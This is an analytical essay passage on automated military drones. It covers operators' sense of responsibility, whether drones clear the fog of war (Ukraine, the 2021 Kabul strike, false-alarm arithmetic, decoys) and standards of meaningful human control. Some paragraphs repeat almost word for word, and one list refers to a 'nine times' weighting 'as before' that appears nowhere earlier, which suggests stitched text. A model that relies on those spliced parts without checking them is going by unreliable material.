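If a display shows a truck in a red box with the words "enemy vehicle, 94%" and a button marked "confirm", the operator may feel that she is checking the software's work. If it showed an unmarked truck and made her select it and type "attack", she would probably feel that she was choosing to kill someone, although the truck, the people in it and the drone would be the same. Cummings thinks designers should therefore avoid anything that makes an attack look like office work or a game.

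The Milgram comparison is suggestive but imperfect. Milgram's participants obeyed a person standing near them, and a surveillance crew that follows a man for weeks sees far more of its victim than they did. The buffer seems more likely with a semi-autonomous attack drone. An operator who marks a distant target may see people only as specks, and if the link then fails, she never gets a closer look. That might protect her from the images that haunted Tom, but also make it easier for her to mark the next target.

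### Feeling less responsible

Psychologists have tested part of this argument by studying how people perceive time. People tend to judge the gap between a deliberate action and its result as shorter than it was, and researchers use this as an indirect measure of how far people feel that they caused the result. In 2012, Bruno Berberian and colleagues had people supervise a simulated aircraft with different autopilot settings. As the autopilot did more, participants shortened the gap less and said they felt less in control.

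In 2016, Emilie Caspar and colleagues used the same measure in an experiment where participants could give each other painful electric shocks. The gap between action and effect seemed longer to participants when an experimenter had ordered the shock than when they had chosen it freely. Together, the two experiments make it plausible that an operator would feel less responsible for a strike that software had recommended and flown. Neither tested this directly, because Berberian's participants shared a task with a machine but hurt nobody, and Caspar's took their orders from a person.

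Feeling in control is also different from feeling responsible. A driver whose brakes fail knows he has no control but may still blame himself for a death, perhaps because he put off a repair. The timing measure captures a sensation in the moment, while guilt can depend on what a person learns and thinks about for years afterwards.

### Approving a strike that nobody can stop

Automation may instead leave the operator with more guilt. Suppose she locks a drone on to a truck and then loses control of the drone, while a second one keeps filming. A boy walks out from behind a house towards the truck, and for the last ten seconds she can only watch. She might feel guilty because she made the decision that killed him and could not correct it.

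The Ukrainian interviews give some support to this, since operators described helplessness as one of the worst things they experienced. But most of them were watching enemy attacks. An operator who launched the attack herself might feel worse because she caused it. She might also feel better, if she can tell herself that she made the right decision given what she knew and that jamming caused what followed. Or she might blame herself for not waiting two more seconds before locking on.

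The 2019 Air Force study comes closest to measuring how shared responsibility affects drone crews. According to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019), crew members were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD if they had seen more events in which bystanders died, and if they felt that they shared responsibility for a bystander's death. Sharing responsibility with a crew and a chain of command evidently doesn't remove the burden, and sharing it with software probably wouldn't either. However, the survey can't establish whether feeling responsible leads to symptoms. It may, but people with PTSD also tend to blame themselves.

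The moral buffer and the added guilt could both be real, because they apply at different times. The buffer affects how easily the operator approves an attack. Guilt comes later, when she sees the footage or hears who was killed. An interface that makes approval feel like paperwork could lead her to approve more attacks with less thought, and leave her with more to regret. Whether she feels that regret depends partly on whether she learns what happened.

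Researchers have measured drone crews' distress, PTSD symptoms and sense of responsibility for bystanders' deaths. Claims that automation raises or lowers any of these are inferred from laboratory tasks and from interviews about other kinds of helplessness. A direct test would compare operators who had steered drones into targets with operators who had used target lock on similar ones. Researchers would ask both groups how responsible they felt on the day of the strike and again a year later, and would separate strikes that harmed bystanders from those that didn't.

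The American defence budget law for 2026 orders a study of how piloting drones in combat affects mental health, according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026). The Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare* says the study must cover PTSD, moral injury, depression, burnout and anxiety among operators and the intelligence staff who support them. If the researchers also record which parts of each attack the software carried out, they could start to separate the effects of automation from those of distance and lost sleep.

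## Whether automation makes the battlefield clearer

Operators would have fewer attacks to regret if they always knew what they were attacking. Many officers and drone makers think that automated drones are bringing this closer, and some think the fog of war has nearly gone already. Their argument has four premises:

1. Automated drones observe more of the battlefield than people could without them.
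2. More observation leads to better identification of what is there.
3. The result reaches the person who has to decide while it is still useful.
4. The enemy cannot undo the gain.

If all four are true, the person who decides is less uncertain. The argument fails if any of them is false. Suppose a drone films a tank under a camouflage net. The film doesn't help the commander if nobody recognises the tank, or if somebody recognises it an hour after it has driven away. If the tank is a rubber dummy, the commander would have been better off without the film.

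People who defend the argument often mean that there is less fog than before, while people who attack it often show only that some remains. Both can be right. Drones reduce the fog if they remove more uncertainty than they add, but they eliminate it only if each of the argument's premises holds almost every time.

### From the Gulf War to Ukraine

The argument about whether technology makes the battlefield clearer is older than small drones. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog* (Kunertova and Herzog, 2024) compares it with claims from the Gulf War of 1990–1991. American forces fought that war with networked computers and precision-guided weapons, and some observers expected this "revolution in military affairs" to remove uncertainty and friction from war. Most scholars replied that no technology is decisive by itself. Bill Owens, an American admiral,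 disagreed with them in his book *Lifting the Fog of War*.

In the 1990s the idea was called network-centric warfare. Its supporters wanted to connect sensors, commanders and weapons so that everyone could use what anyone saw. A gun crew could then fire at a tank that an aircraft had spotted behind a hill. Such a network gets more observations to more people sooner, which covers the first and third premises, but it doesn't make the observations correct or stop the enemy from interfering with them. Kunertova and Herzog see military AI as the next stage, in which software is supposed to sort the mass of data that the networks collect.

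Ruslan Pukhov, who runs a defence research centre in Moscow, makes perhaps the fullest current case that the battlefield is becoming clearer. Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow*, an explainer from October 2025, summarises his view that thousands of drones now stream video from the front and the rear directly to commanders, which has almost eliminated the fog of war. The great commanders of the past were famous for guessing what the enemy would do, which commanders can now watch as it happens. Pukhov expects that commanders at every level will soon have a transparent battlefield and will immediately destroy whatever they see.

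Baluyevsky and Pukhov (2026), in *The Digital War Is the New Reality*, list "the dissipation of the fog of war" among the most important results of the drone revolution. Yuri Baluyevsky is a former chief of the Russian general staff. They think neither army can secretly gather a large force for an attack any more. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also describes a transparent battlefield in his essay *The Dawn of Automated Warfare*, where anything that moves near the front is hit within minutes. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones and the End of the Fog of War?* makes the strongest claim, that connectivity and surveillance have "effectively dissolved" the fog.

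Some of these writers have reasons to present the change as dramatic. Baluyevsky and Pukhov are urging Russia to catch up in computing power. LB.ua names Schmidt's company, Swift Beat, as the maker of Bumblebee, the drone that hit the warehouse at Borysivka. These writers may still be right, and the war in Ukraine offers plenty of evidence on each premise.

### What drones see near the front

Close to the front, drones clearly observe more than anyone could before. Meduza reports that dozens or even hundreds of drone operators work just behind the line, attacking anything that moves within 10 to 15 kilometres, and that relay drones have extended this range to as much as 30 kilometres. Commercial satellites add to what drones observe. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, reports that the time between successive satellite views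 of a place fell from hours in 2022 to minutes in 2025. Some of these satellites use radar, which works at night and through cloud.

However, this surveillance depends mostly on the number of drones, not on automation. Meduza notes that each drone still needed its own operator in late 2025. Autopilots make the drones easier to fly, and software helps people search the footage, but an army with as many cheap drones but no recognition software would still see a great deal.

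The best evidence that both armies can see well is that they have started fighting in smaller groups. In early 2024, companies and even battalions held positions and carried out assaults together. By October 2025, groups of two to five soldiers did much of the fighting, on foot or on motorcycles. The armies are unlikely to have given up the advantages of numbers unless large groups attracted attacks.

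The new Russian tactics also show what drones miss. Baluyevsky and Pukhov cite DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the war, which describes camouflaged groups of two to four men creeping past Ukrainian positions to try to reach the drone operators and mortar crews behind them. This would be suicidal if drones had eliminated the fog of war. Drones have made it very hard to hide a battalion, but a group this small can still avoid detection.

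Kunertova and Herzog also point out that small drones, like other consumer electronics, cope poorly with bad weather. Strong wind and heavy rain cause trouble, and cold drains the batteries, which shortens the drones' range. An army that relies on them may therefore see least during a winter storm, when an enemy might choose to move.

Jamming can cut a drone's video, but it can also leave the picture clear while making the location wrong. Kostiuk and colleagues describe how Russian jamming of satellite navigation made Ukrainian drones miscalculate their position. If a drone is 200 metres from its calculated position, an operator may correctly identify a howitzer but send the artillery coordinates for an empty field.

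Meduza rejects Pukhov's conclusion because both armies can still move reserves to threatened parts of the front, and neither can do much to stop the other. This is good evidence that seeing a target does not guarantee destroying it, but weaker evidence that the fog of war persists, since a commander might see a column of lorries in a satellite image and have no weapon that can reach it.

### Eight hours over Kabul

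More observation usually helps people to identify things. Somebody who watches a man for ten minutes may see that his long, thin bundle is a fishing rod. But people can also watch for hours and become more confident in a mistaken identification, as happened before an American drone strike in Kabul.

On 29 August 2021, American forces were leaving Afghanistan. An attack at Kabul airport had killed 13 Americans three days earlier. According to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, the military had intelligence that another attack was imminent and that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla. The military followed a white Corolla for about eight hours.

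The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike* describes documents showing that analysts saw him load a package into the boot. They judged it to be explosives because of its size and how carefully he handled it. The strike killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) lists the failure to notice a child just before the strike among the errors.

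Even the explosion seemed to support the military's mistaken belief about the target. The military first announced that it was confident it had hit its target and that further blasts from the car indicated a large amount of explosives. It admitted the error in September, and the responsible commander, General Frank McKenzie, called the strike "a tragic mistake", CBS News reported.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated for 45 days and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. He found that the team in Qatar responsible for the strike had made a series of assumptions over the eight hours, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret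 new evidence as support for what one already believes.

Confirmation bias makes long observation dangerous. Suppose the odds that a certain driver is a bomber are 1 to 1,000 before anyone starts watching. Over the day he does ten things, such as stopping at a house, meeting a man and loading a heavy bag. An innocent driver is just as likely to do each of them as a bomber is, so the odds should still be 1 to 1,000 in the evening. But analysts who expect an attack might think a bomber is twice as likely to do each thing. They then double the odds ten times and reach 1,024 to 1,000, slightly better than even. After five more observations, they would put the odds at about 33 to 1.

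Watching for longer could also have corrected the mistake, because it gives analysts more chances to see evidence that the driver is innocent. If the driver does something that an innocent person is 20 times as likely to do as a bomber, the odds that the driver is a bomber should fall to a twentieth of what they were. But the analysts have to look for such evidence and weigh it correctly. An army could assign one analyst to argue that the driver is innocent.

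Said warned against drawing conclusions about other strikes from a "very unique" case, in which people had to act quickly and under serious threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagrees and criticises the methods of the whole programme. The time pressure was certainly unusual, but the ambiguity was ordinary, because people load cars everywhere. Still, the public knows about this strike because it went wrong, and nobody publishes a list of the attacks that operators called off after a longer look. The case shows that long observation can end in a confident mistake, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

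The people in Qatar misread the video, so the strike is evidence about human observation rather than automation. Recognition software might have correctly labelled the vehicle a "white Toyota Corolla" without changing the outcome.

### Twenty targets among a thousand objects

Fear of another attack doesn't affect recognition software, but most of its alerts can be false when real targets are rare. Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 objects that might be military vehicles, of which 20 really are. If the software finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other objects, it will flag 18 military vehicles and 49 other objects, so about 73% of its alerts will be false.

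If a drone's detection software scans 1,000 objects, 20 of which are targets, and flags 90% of the targets and 5% of everything else, it will flag 18 targets and 49 tractors, lorries and garden sheds. Only 18 of the 67 flagged objects, or 27%, will be targets, because the other objects far outnumber the targets.

An operator then checks the reports. Suppose she passes 90% of the true ones and stops 80% of the false ones. On average, about 16 true reports and 10 false ones get through, so 62% of the reports she passes are true. A second operator also passes 90% of the true reports but stops only 40% of the false ones, perhaps because he is tired or trusts the software too much. Only 36% of the reports he passes are true.

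| Stage | Targets | Other objects | Share that are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the drone sees | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| What the software reports | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| What the careful operator passes on | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% |
| What the careless operator passes on | 16.2 | 29.4 | 36% |

The software is still very useful. An object it has flagged is about 13 times as likely to be a target as one picked at random. If the operator needs 20 seconds to look at each object, checking all 1,000 would take her more than five and a half hours, while checking the 67 flagged objects would take 22 minutes. The danger is that somebody reads "finds 90% of targets" as "is right 90% of the time". For 90% of its reports to be right, the software would have to flag only two of the 980 objects that are not targets, an error rate of 0.2%.

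With these numbers, better software doesn't make up for careless checking. If the maker halves the false reports from 49 to 24.5, correct reports rise to 52% of those the careless operator passes on, which is still a lower share than the careful operator achieved with the old software.

The share of reports that are right also depends on where the drone flies. Over a quiet area with two targets among 1,000 objects, the same software would produce about two true reports and 50 false ones, so only 3% or 4% would be right. An army that extends its surveillance from the front into the countryside behind it therefore observes more, but a larger share of its reports are false. An operator who learned to trust the software at the front may not realise that reports from the same software are much less reliable in the countryside.

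### Getting the picture to the person who decides

Ukraine has made its greatest progress on speed. Kostiuk and colleagues report that satellite internet has allowed Ukrainian forces to attack a target less than five minutes after spotting it. A program called Armor is meant to cut the time units need to coordinate an attack from more than 25 minutes to between five and seven. Delta, a shared digital map, combines reports from drones, satellites, microphones and soldiers, so one brigade can use what another has detected.

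This speed depends on connections that can fail. Ukraine had about 5,000 Starlink satellite terminals in the spring of 2022 and perhaps 200,000 by October 2025, and all of them depend on one company, SpaceX. Kunertova and Herzog write that SpaceX did not let Ukraine use Starlink for military purposes over Crimea. A decision by the company can therefore cut off a commander's view of the battlefield just as jamming can.

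Surveillance also produces far too much data for people to look at. Ukraine processes tens of terabytes of it a day. If 20 terabytes of that were video at five megabits a second, it would run for almost 9,000 hours, and watching it all once would take more than 1,100 people, each working an eight-hour shift. Kostiuk and colleagues argue that the problem has changed from seeing the battlefield to managing the flow of information and people's mental workload.

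Software has to do much of this sorting, since people can't. But when a program ranks pictures for a commander, nobody sees the ones at the bottom of the list. A program trained to find tanks may rank a picture of a man with a camouflaged antenna that low, and the commander can't tell from the map that the man is missing.

Faster systems also deliver false reports sooner. In the example with 67 reports, an operator who takes 20 seconds over each can check 15 of them in five minutes. An army that wants to attack within five minutes must employ more operators, ignore most of the reports or check them less carefully. The third option takes the fewest resources, but the careful operator would then check reports no better than the careless one.

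### Decoys

Modern military dummies have to fool several kinds of sensor. Gazeta.Ru's *Война муляжей* (2025) describes inflatable tanks with heaters that imitate a warm engine in a thermal camera, and rigid models with up to hundreds of parts. Both kinds can carry devices that imitate radio signals. Focus's *Война муляжей и мистификаций* (2025), a translation of an article from the American magazine The National Interest, adds that some dummy tanks can drive themselves. Plywood copies of the M777 howitzer, which soldiers can put together in minutes, are among the most popular Ukrainian dummies.

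Placing a dummy well matters as much as building it. Roman Nasonov, a Russian reserve colonel, told Gazeta.Ru that dummies work best where the enemy expects to find the real thing. If a battalion would normally keep a mortar battery in a certain area, the enemy will search for it there, so a clever commander prepares three sites, two of them fake. An enemy who can't tell them apart and can attack only one has a one in three chance of hitting the mortars. A well-informed enemy can be easier to deceive this way, because it knows how battalions normally deploy.

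Adding 20 good decoys to the example with 1,000 objects would make the reports considerably less accurate. If the software flags decoys as often as real targets, 90% of the time, it makes 18 true reports and 67 false ones, so 21% are right instead of 27%. The drop is larger for the careful operator. If she stops only 20% of the flagged decoys, about 14 get through, and the share of correct reports among those she passes on falls from 62% to 40%.

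Decoys can make drone operators spare real soldiers as well as attack dummies. UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів* relays a 2024 report about Russian mannequins in uniform, lined up in a wood. Keir Giles of the think tank Chatham House said that Russian soldiers often play dead when they see a drone overhead, and that mannequins could make operators doubt whether they have the right target. An operator who has already wasted drones on mannequins may hesitate to attack a soldier who is lying still.

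Russia now seems to be trying to deceive software in particular. In November 2026, UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* described pickup trucks with mannequins and mock machine guns, made to look like mobile anti-drone teams, along roads in occupied Ukraine. Ukrainian drones with machine vision had been attacking supply lorries on these roads, and the dummies are probably meant to distract the drones. A person might become suspicious because the gunners never move, but a program that compares shapes would not detect this unless its makers had trained it to check for movement.

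Drones can be decoys. In late 2022, Russia began planning what it called Operation False Target, in which armed drones fly with dozens of unarmed ones stuffed with foam or rags. They all look the same on radar. Lidovky.cz's *Ničivé drony ukryté v houfu „hadráků“. Rusko mate Ukrajinu operací Falešný cíl*, which relays a 2024 Associated Press investigation, quotes someone familiar with the production, who said the aim was to leave the enemy completely uncertain whether a drone was deadly or a foam toy. Serhii Beskrestnov estimated that more than half of the drones flying towards Ukraine were decoys. Some decoys also carried cameras that showed Russia the positions of Ukrainian air defences when they opened fire.

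It is hard to say how well these decoys work. UNN says there are no reliable data on the roadside mannequins. Focus relays a BBC claim that more than half of some types of weapon deployed in Ukraine are imitations, but that doesn't show how many of them fool anyone. Still, decoys don't have to succeed often to be worth making, because a plywood gun recovers its cost if it attracts a single shell or drone.

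Defenses against deception also improve. Kostiuk and colleagues describe Ukrainian analysts who trained software on flight patterns, sounds and sensor readings to tell crude decoy drones from dangerous ones. Each additional sensor makes a convincing decoy more expensive, since the decoy needs the right heat and noise as well as the right shape. The enemy can therefore undo part of the gain from automated drones, but doing so costs money, and both sides have to keep spending.

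### Kunertova and Herzog's finding

Kunertova and Herzog concluded that new technologies had changed the fog of war in Ukraine but not lifted it. They looked at drones, AI, hypersonic missiles and intelligence from public sources such as social media and commercial satellites. They thought a technology could reduce uncertainty either by making one side so much stronger that people could predict who would win, or by showing commanders more of what was happening. They found that none of the four had brought clarity in either way.

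They give four reasons. New technology creates new weaknesses, such as the phone signals that reveal where soldiers are hiding. Countermeasures reduce the advantage of surprise. People still matter, and a drone's success depends heavily on its operator. They report that newly formed units under politically appointed commanders commonly hit with 10 to 15% of their drones, while expertly trained units can reach 70 or 80%. Finally, new weapons complicate decisions, partly because governments exaggerate what the weapons can do. Russia presented its Kinzhal missile as a new hypersonic weapon, but it turned out to be a modified ballistic missile. Ukraine shot several down with a Patriot system.

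This is convincing evidence that the fog hasn't gone. But predicting who will win a war is different from seeing the battlefield. Two chess players can both see every piece and still not know who will win. Meduza argues in a similar way when it points out that Ukraine hasn't won despite periods with more and better drones. But a stalemate is what one might expect if both armies can see each other well enough to stop every large attack.

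Kunertova and Herzog also claim that some of the new technologies have thickened the fog, but their evidence doesn't show this. They list new uncertainties, such as misleading captions on satellite pictures, without weighing them against the old ones that have shrunk. For example, a sergeant who used to send two men to see what was behind a wood can now look for himself with a drone. To show that the fog is thicker overall, researchers would have to measure how often commanders were wrong about the enemy before and after their units received drones, and nobody appears to have published such a study.

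Their paper dates from early 2024, when Ukraine's AI drones mainly pointed out targets for human pilots. Recognition software has improved since then, but their point that software can recognise objects without being aware of a situation still holds. A better label for Ahmadi's car would not have revealed what he was doing with it.

### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, explain why people would still have difficult decisions to make even if recognition software became excellent. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using the available information to fill in what is missing, which needn't concern the future. When software labels a blurred shape as a truck, it is predicting what a sharper picture would show. Judgement means deciding how valuable each result is.

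The example with 1,000 objects shows the difference. The software and the careful operator together produce a report that is 62% likely to be right. Whether to attack depends on how bad a mistake would be:

- If the false reports are mostly dummies and empty sheds, a mistake wastes a cheap drone. An army that considers this a quarter as bad as letting a target escape should attack whenever the chance of a real target is above 20%.
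- If it considers a mistake exactly as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 50%.
- If a mistake would kill a civilian, and the army again counts that as nine times as bad, the threshold is 90% as before.

The same 62% therefore justifies an attack in the first two cases and rules it out in the third. People have to choose the factor of nine, because no amount of video can determine it, and they may disagree or choose badly.

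Goldfarb and Lindsay add an argument from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter, because they use the two together. Similarly, when predictions become easier to produce, demand for judgement rises, because somebody has to decide which predictions are worth acting on. In a later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that good data also becomes more valuable. They expect wars fought with AI to remain uncertain and controversial.

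Commanders can sometimes make a judgement in advance and apply it many times. An order to attack every rocket launcher north of a river settles hundreds of cases at once, and software can carry it out. This approach works as long as the cases are alike. If a launcher is parked beside a hospital, somebody has to notice the hospital and make a new judgement.

Machines therefore do better than people where data are plentiful and the aim is clear, as in supplying an army with fuel, and worse where data are scarce and the aim is in dispute, as in strategy. Goldfarb and Lindsay use targeting errors to show what happens when the aim is clear but the data are poor. A machine assigned to attack enemy tanks attacks something else. They also expect an enemy to respond to good predictions by changing the problem. The mannequins beside the road are a simple example.

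But faster prediction can decide a fight even if it leaves every hard judgement to people. Suppose an enemy howitzer fires and drives away ten minutes later. A unit that needs 25 minutes to coordinate an attack will never hit it, while a unit that needs six has a good chance. Deciding to destroy a howitzer that is shelling the unit takes little thought, so the side that locates the other's gun first wins the duel.

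Kostiuk and colleagues support this reply. They found that the decisive advantage in Ukraine came from filtering information and acting on it faster than the enemy, not from visibility alone. CIA director John Ratcliffe has also credited cheap, accurate drones that use AI with helping Ukraine hold off a larger army, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TSN's *Россияне начали выставлять манекены вместо военных* (2026). His opinion deserves some weight because he has access to intelligence, but the report doesn't explain how he separated the effect of the AI from that of the drones.

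Goldfarb and Lindsay can accept much of this, because they already argue that machines have the advantage when data are plentiful and the aim is clear. They wrote in 2020 that such situations are rare in war. But these situations look common in the strip of land along the Ukrainian front, which is under camera surveillance day and night and which most civilians have left. Their claim fits better in a city, or on a supply road where lorries carry both shells and bread.

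A unit can also win by acting faster without seeing the battlefield more clearly. Even if only 36% of its reports are right, it can beat a slower opponent if it has enough drones to attack every suspected target. When both sides become equally fast, neither has a speed advantage, and both have less time to check their reports.

### Which kinds of uncertainty automation reduces

Automation doesn't have the same effect on all five kinds of uncertainty a drone operator faces, and what helps one side may hurt the other. The table lists a judgment on each kind. In Ukraine both armies have drones, so both columns apply to each army.

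| Kind of uncertainty | For the side using the drones | For its enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Much less near the front, somewhat less behind it | More |
| Ambiguous information | Less about what an object is, hardly less about what it is for | Little change |
| Deception | More | More |
| Intentions and chance | Less about large movements, little change otherwise | More |
| Own forces and machines | Less about where soldiers are, more about what drones are doing | More |

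The strongest case that automation makes the battlefield clearer is that it supplies missing information. Drones let operators see places where no scout could survive, though less reliably in a storm or under jamming. The enemy also loses information, because soldiers who hide in cellars and move in groups of three can't look around much. They also don't know whether a drone has already seen them.

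Closer pictures can reduce ambiguity about an object's shape. They can show whether it is a tank or a tractor, and software can make that distinction quickly for thousands of objects. The Kabul analysts had a different problem, since they could see the package but not why Ahmadi was carrying it. Automation also leaves the enemy's own ambiguous pictures much as they were.

Both sides now use more deception. When an army chooses targets from camera footage, its enemy has a reason to set up decoys, and an army launching drones can hide the armed ones among foam copies. Better sensors will detect many of today's decoys, but decoy makers will learn from those sensors what to imitate next.

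Drone surveillance can reveal large plans, such as an armoured attack, before they are carried out, because a general can't hide 50 tanks behind a hill for a week. It can't reveal what a single driver means to do, or prevent a bus from turning into the street. Drones also make the next few minutes harder for enemy forces to foresee, since they can be attacked within five minutes of being seen.

Automation has mixed effects on what an army knows about its own forces. It can provide a shared map of every friendly unit's position, which Ramos lacked in Khowst, although Russian jamming has interfered with the systems that track friendly units. But operators now have to keep track of what their drones do autonomously, and armies struggle to keep thousands of drones in the air out of each other's way. The enemy's commanders probably know even less about their own troops, who are scattered in small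 groups and can give away their position with a radio call. Those commanders may wait hours to learn whether three men they sent into a wood are still alive.

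## When a person's approval amounts to control

A person's approval of each attack, which armed forces often cite as proof that people control their drones, does not show how much that person knew about the target. One operator may approve an attack after watching a truck for ten minutes, while another, who may hardly know what the target is, presses "confirm" because a red box has appeared and a countdown is running.

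Meaningful human control is a standard that requires a person to understand, intend and be able to influence a use of force, not merely trigger it. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. By this standard, the operator who answered the countdown triggered the attack but probably didn't control it.

### The loop, human judgement and legal responsibility

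Requiring a person's approval doesn't ensure that the person knows enough, or can do enough, to control the weapon. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, because people rely on machines too much. People can also control a weapon without approving each of its actions, for example by sending it only where it can harm no one but the enemy.

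The United States uses a different standard. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over ...". Just Security notes that nobody has formally defined "appropriate". In 2016, the American mission to the United Nations said the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. Kahn adds that the wording covers every kind of system and doesn't absolve people of responsibility when a weapon acts by itself.

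The American standard is weaker than meaningful human control in two ways. First, a commander can meet it by exercising judgement entirely before launch, even if nobody can influence the weapon afterwards. Second, it applies to what a drone's design allows, so a drone can meet it even if its operator has no time for judgement on a particular day.

Legal responsibility for an attack is different from control over it. A commander can be responsible for an attack that he didn't control, and an operator who has complete control can act within the law. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) summarises the main duties under the law of war: to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. These duties apply whatever weapon an army uses.

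### Tracking and tracing

The most influential account of what control requires is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions into two conditions for control.

Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose an operator attacks a truck because it is carrying shells to the front. If the soldiers beside it raise their hands, she has a strong reason to stop. While her link to the drone works, the drone responds to that reason because she can turn it away. If the link fails, the drone responds only to the truck's appearance, which hasn't changed.

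The condition can be met without anyone steering the drone. If the drone could reliably recognise surrender and break off the attack by itself, it would respond to the operator's reasons better than an ordinary drone with a jammed radio. Automation can therefore increase human control, though no software is known to recognise surrender reliably enough.

Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for what it does. Suppose a programmer knows that a drone's software mistakes snow-covered tractors for tanks, but not where the army is using the drone. The operator knows that it is snowing, but not that the software makes this error. Together they know enough to prevent a mistake,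 but neither understands the danger, so an attack by the drone would fail the condition.

Both conditions are matters of degree, and neither tells an operator whether to approve the truck on her screen. Five practical tests make them easier to apply:

- **Information.** Can the person see enough to tell the target from things it would be wrong to attack, and to know who is nearby?
- **Time.** Can they examine this information and think about it before they have to decide?
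- **Knowledge of the system's limits.** Do they know when the software makes mistakes, and what the drone will do if the link fails?
- **Power to refuse.** Can they reject or call off the attack, without punishment for a reasonable refusal?
- **Limits on area and duration.** Will the drone stop before it reaches places or times that the person didn't consider?

Passing all five tests doesn't guarantee a good decision. The crew of the Vincennes had the correct data on their screens and full authority to hold fire, but they still shot down an airliner. An operator in control is responsible for her decision even when it is a terrible mistake.

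### Four attacks

The table applies the tests to four attacks. It leaves out knowledge of the system's limits, which depends on training in every case.

| Test | Marked target, link working | Marked target, link lost | Machine's suggestion, approved within seconds | Search for a type of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Improves as the drone gets closer | None after the link fails | Mostly what the software has picked out | The area and the type of target |
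| Time | Until shortly before impact | Only before the link fails | Often too little | Plenty, but before launch |
| Power to refuse | Until shortly before impact | Ends with the link | Exists, but hard to use | May end at launch |
| Area and duration | One object, a few seconds | One object, a few seconds | Usually one object | Whatever the commander sets |

An operator has the most control when she marks a truck as the target and keeps watching it over a working link to the drone, because she can correct a mistake as the picture improves. She loses that ability if she turns to another drone while the first is diving, or if nobody has taught her how to release its lock on the truck.

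If the link fails after she has marked the truck, the attack depends on a decision she can no longer change. This isn't unusual in war. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, imagines two F-35 fighters that lose contact with headquarters on their way to attack a fortified building. The pilots check fuel, threats and the risk to bystanders, decide to go on, and release missiles from long range. The pilots then leave, and the missiles adjust their own approach and aim. Visser treats this as human control because the pilots had the relevant facts when they made the final decision to attack.

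The same reasoning works for a locked drone only if the facts are likely to stay the same until impact. A fortified building stays in place, and planners may have studied it for weeks, but a truck outside a shop could drive away. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. Once the link has failed, the operator can't learn anything new about the target. She therefore has enough control if the link fails four seconds before the drone hits an isolated gun, but not if it fails 16 seconds before the drone hits a truck in a busy street.

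When software suggests a target and the operator has only a few seconds to approve it, her control may be weak even though the communications link is working. If she needs 20 seconds to check for civilians and has five, she has to accept or reject the suggestion without finishing the check. Experiments on automation bias suggest that she will often accept it. But five seconds can be enough when there is less to check. An operator approving an attack on a drone that is flying towards a city at night, in airspace closed to other aircraft, has much less to check than one approving an attack on a car.

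A commander who sends a drone to search an area for tanks doesn't choose a particular tank. Anews points out that the operator of such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* quotes Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, the developer who described the test near Bakhmut, as saying of his ten drones, "Everything it sees will be killed." If this is accurate, the people who launched them controlled the attack only by choosing the area and the time.

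Limits on the area and duration of a search can make mistakes much less likely. Suppose a drone searches 20 square kilometres, each containing ten tractors, lorries and wrecks that look a little like tanks, and its software mistakes one in 200 of these objects for a tank. If the drone finds no real tank first, it examines all 200 objects and has about a 63% chance of making at least one mistake. If it searches only one square kilometre, it examines ten objects and the chance falls to about 5%. A shorter search also leaves less time for a school bus to drive into the area.

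Control over such a search is therefore weak unless the commander knows the area well, keeps it small and has good reason to think that everything of that type in it is a lawful target. A search for warships in an empty stretch of sea might meet these conditions, but a search for people with rifles in a village wouldn't, because farmers and police officers also carry rifles. Responsibility is also hard to settle afterwards. In Just Security's example of a tank formation that scatters before a swarm of drones arrives, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful attack on what the drones found instead.

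### Can anyone check it?

Critics object that "meaningful human control" is too vague to verify. Just Security calls it as ambiguous as the American phrase. Two governments could sign a treaty requiring it and then do completely different things.

An army can make the standard precise for a given drone and place. If the warhead is dangerous within ten metres and the drone flies at 25 metres a second, an army could forbid operators from locking on from more than 200 metres away, or when anyone is visible within 22 metres of the target. The drone covers 200 metres in eight seconds, and a person walks 12 metres in that time, so nobody who was more than 22 metres away could walk into danger before it hit. An instructor could check recordings for both conditions. The rule wouldn't protect somebody who was running or hidden behind a wall.

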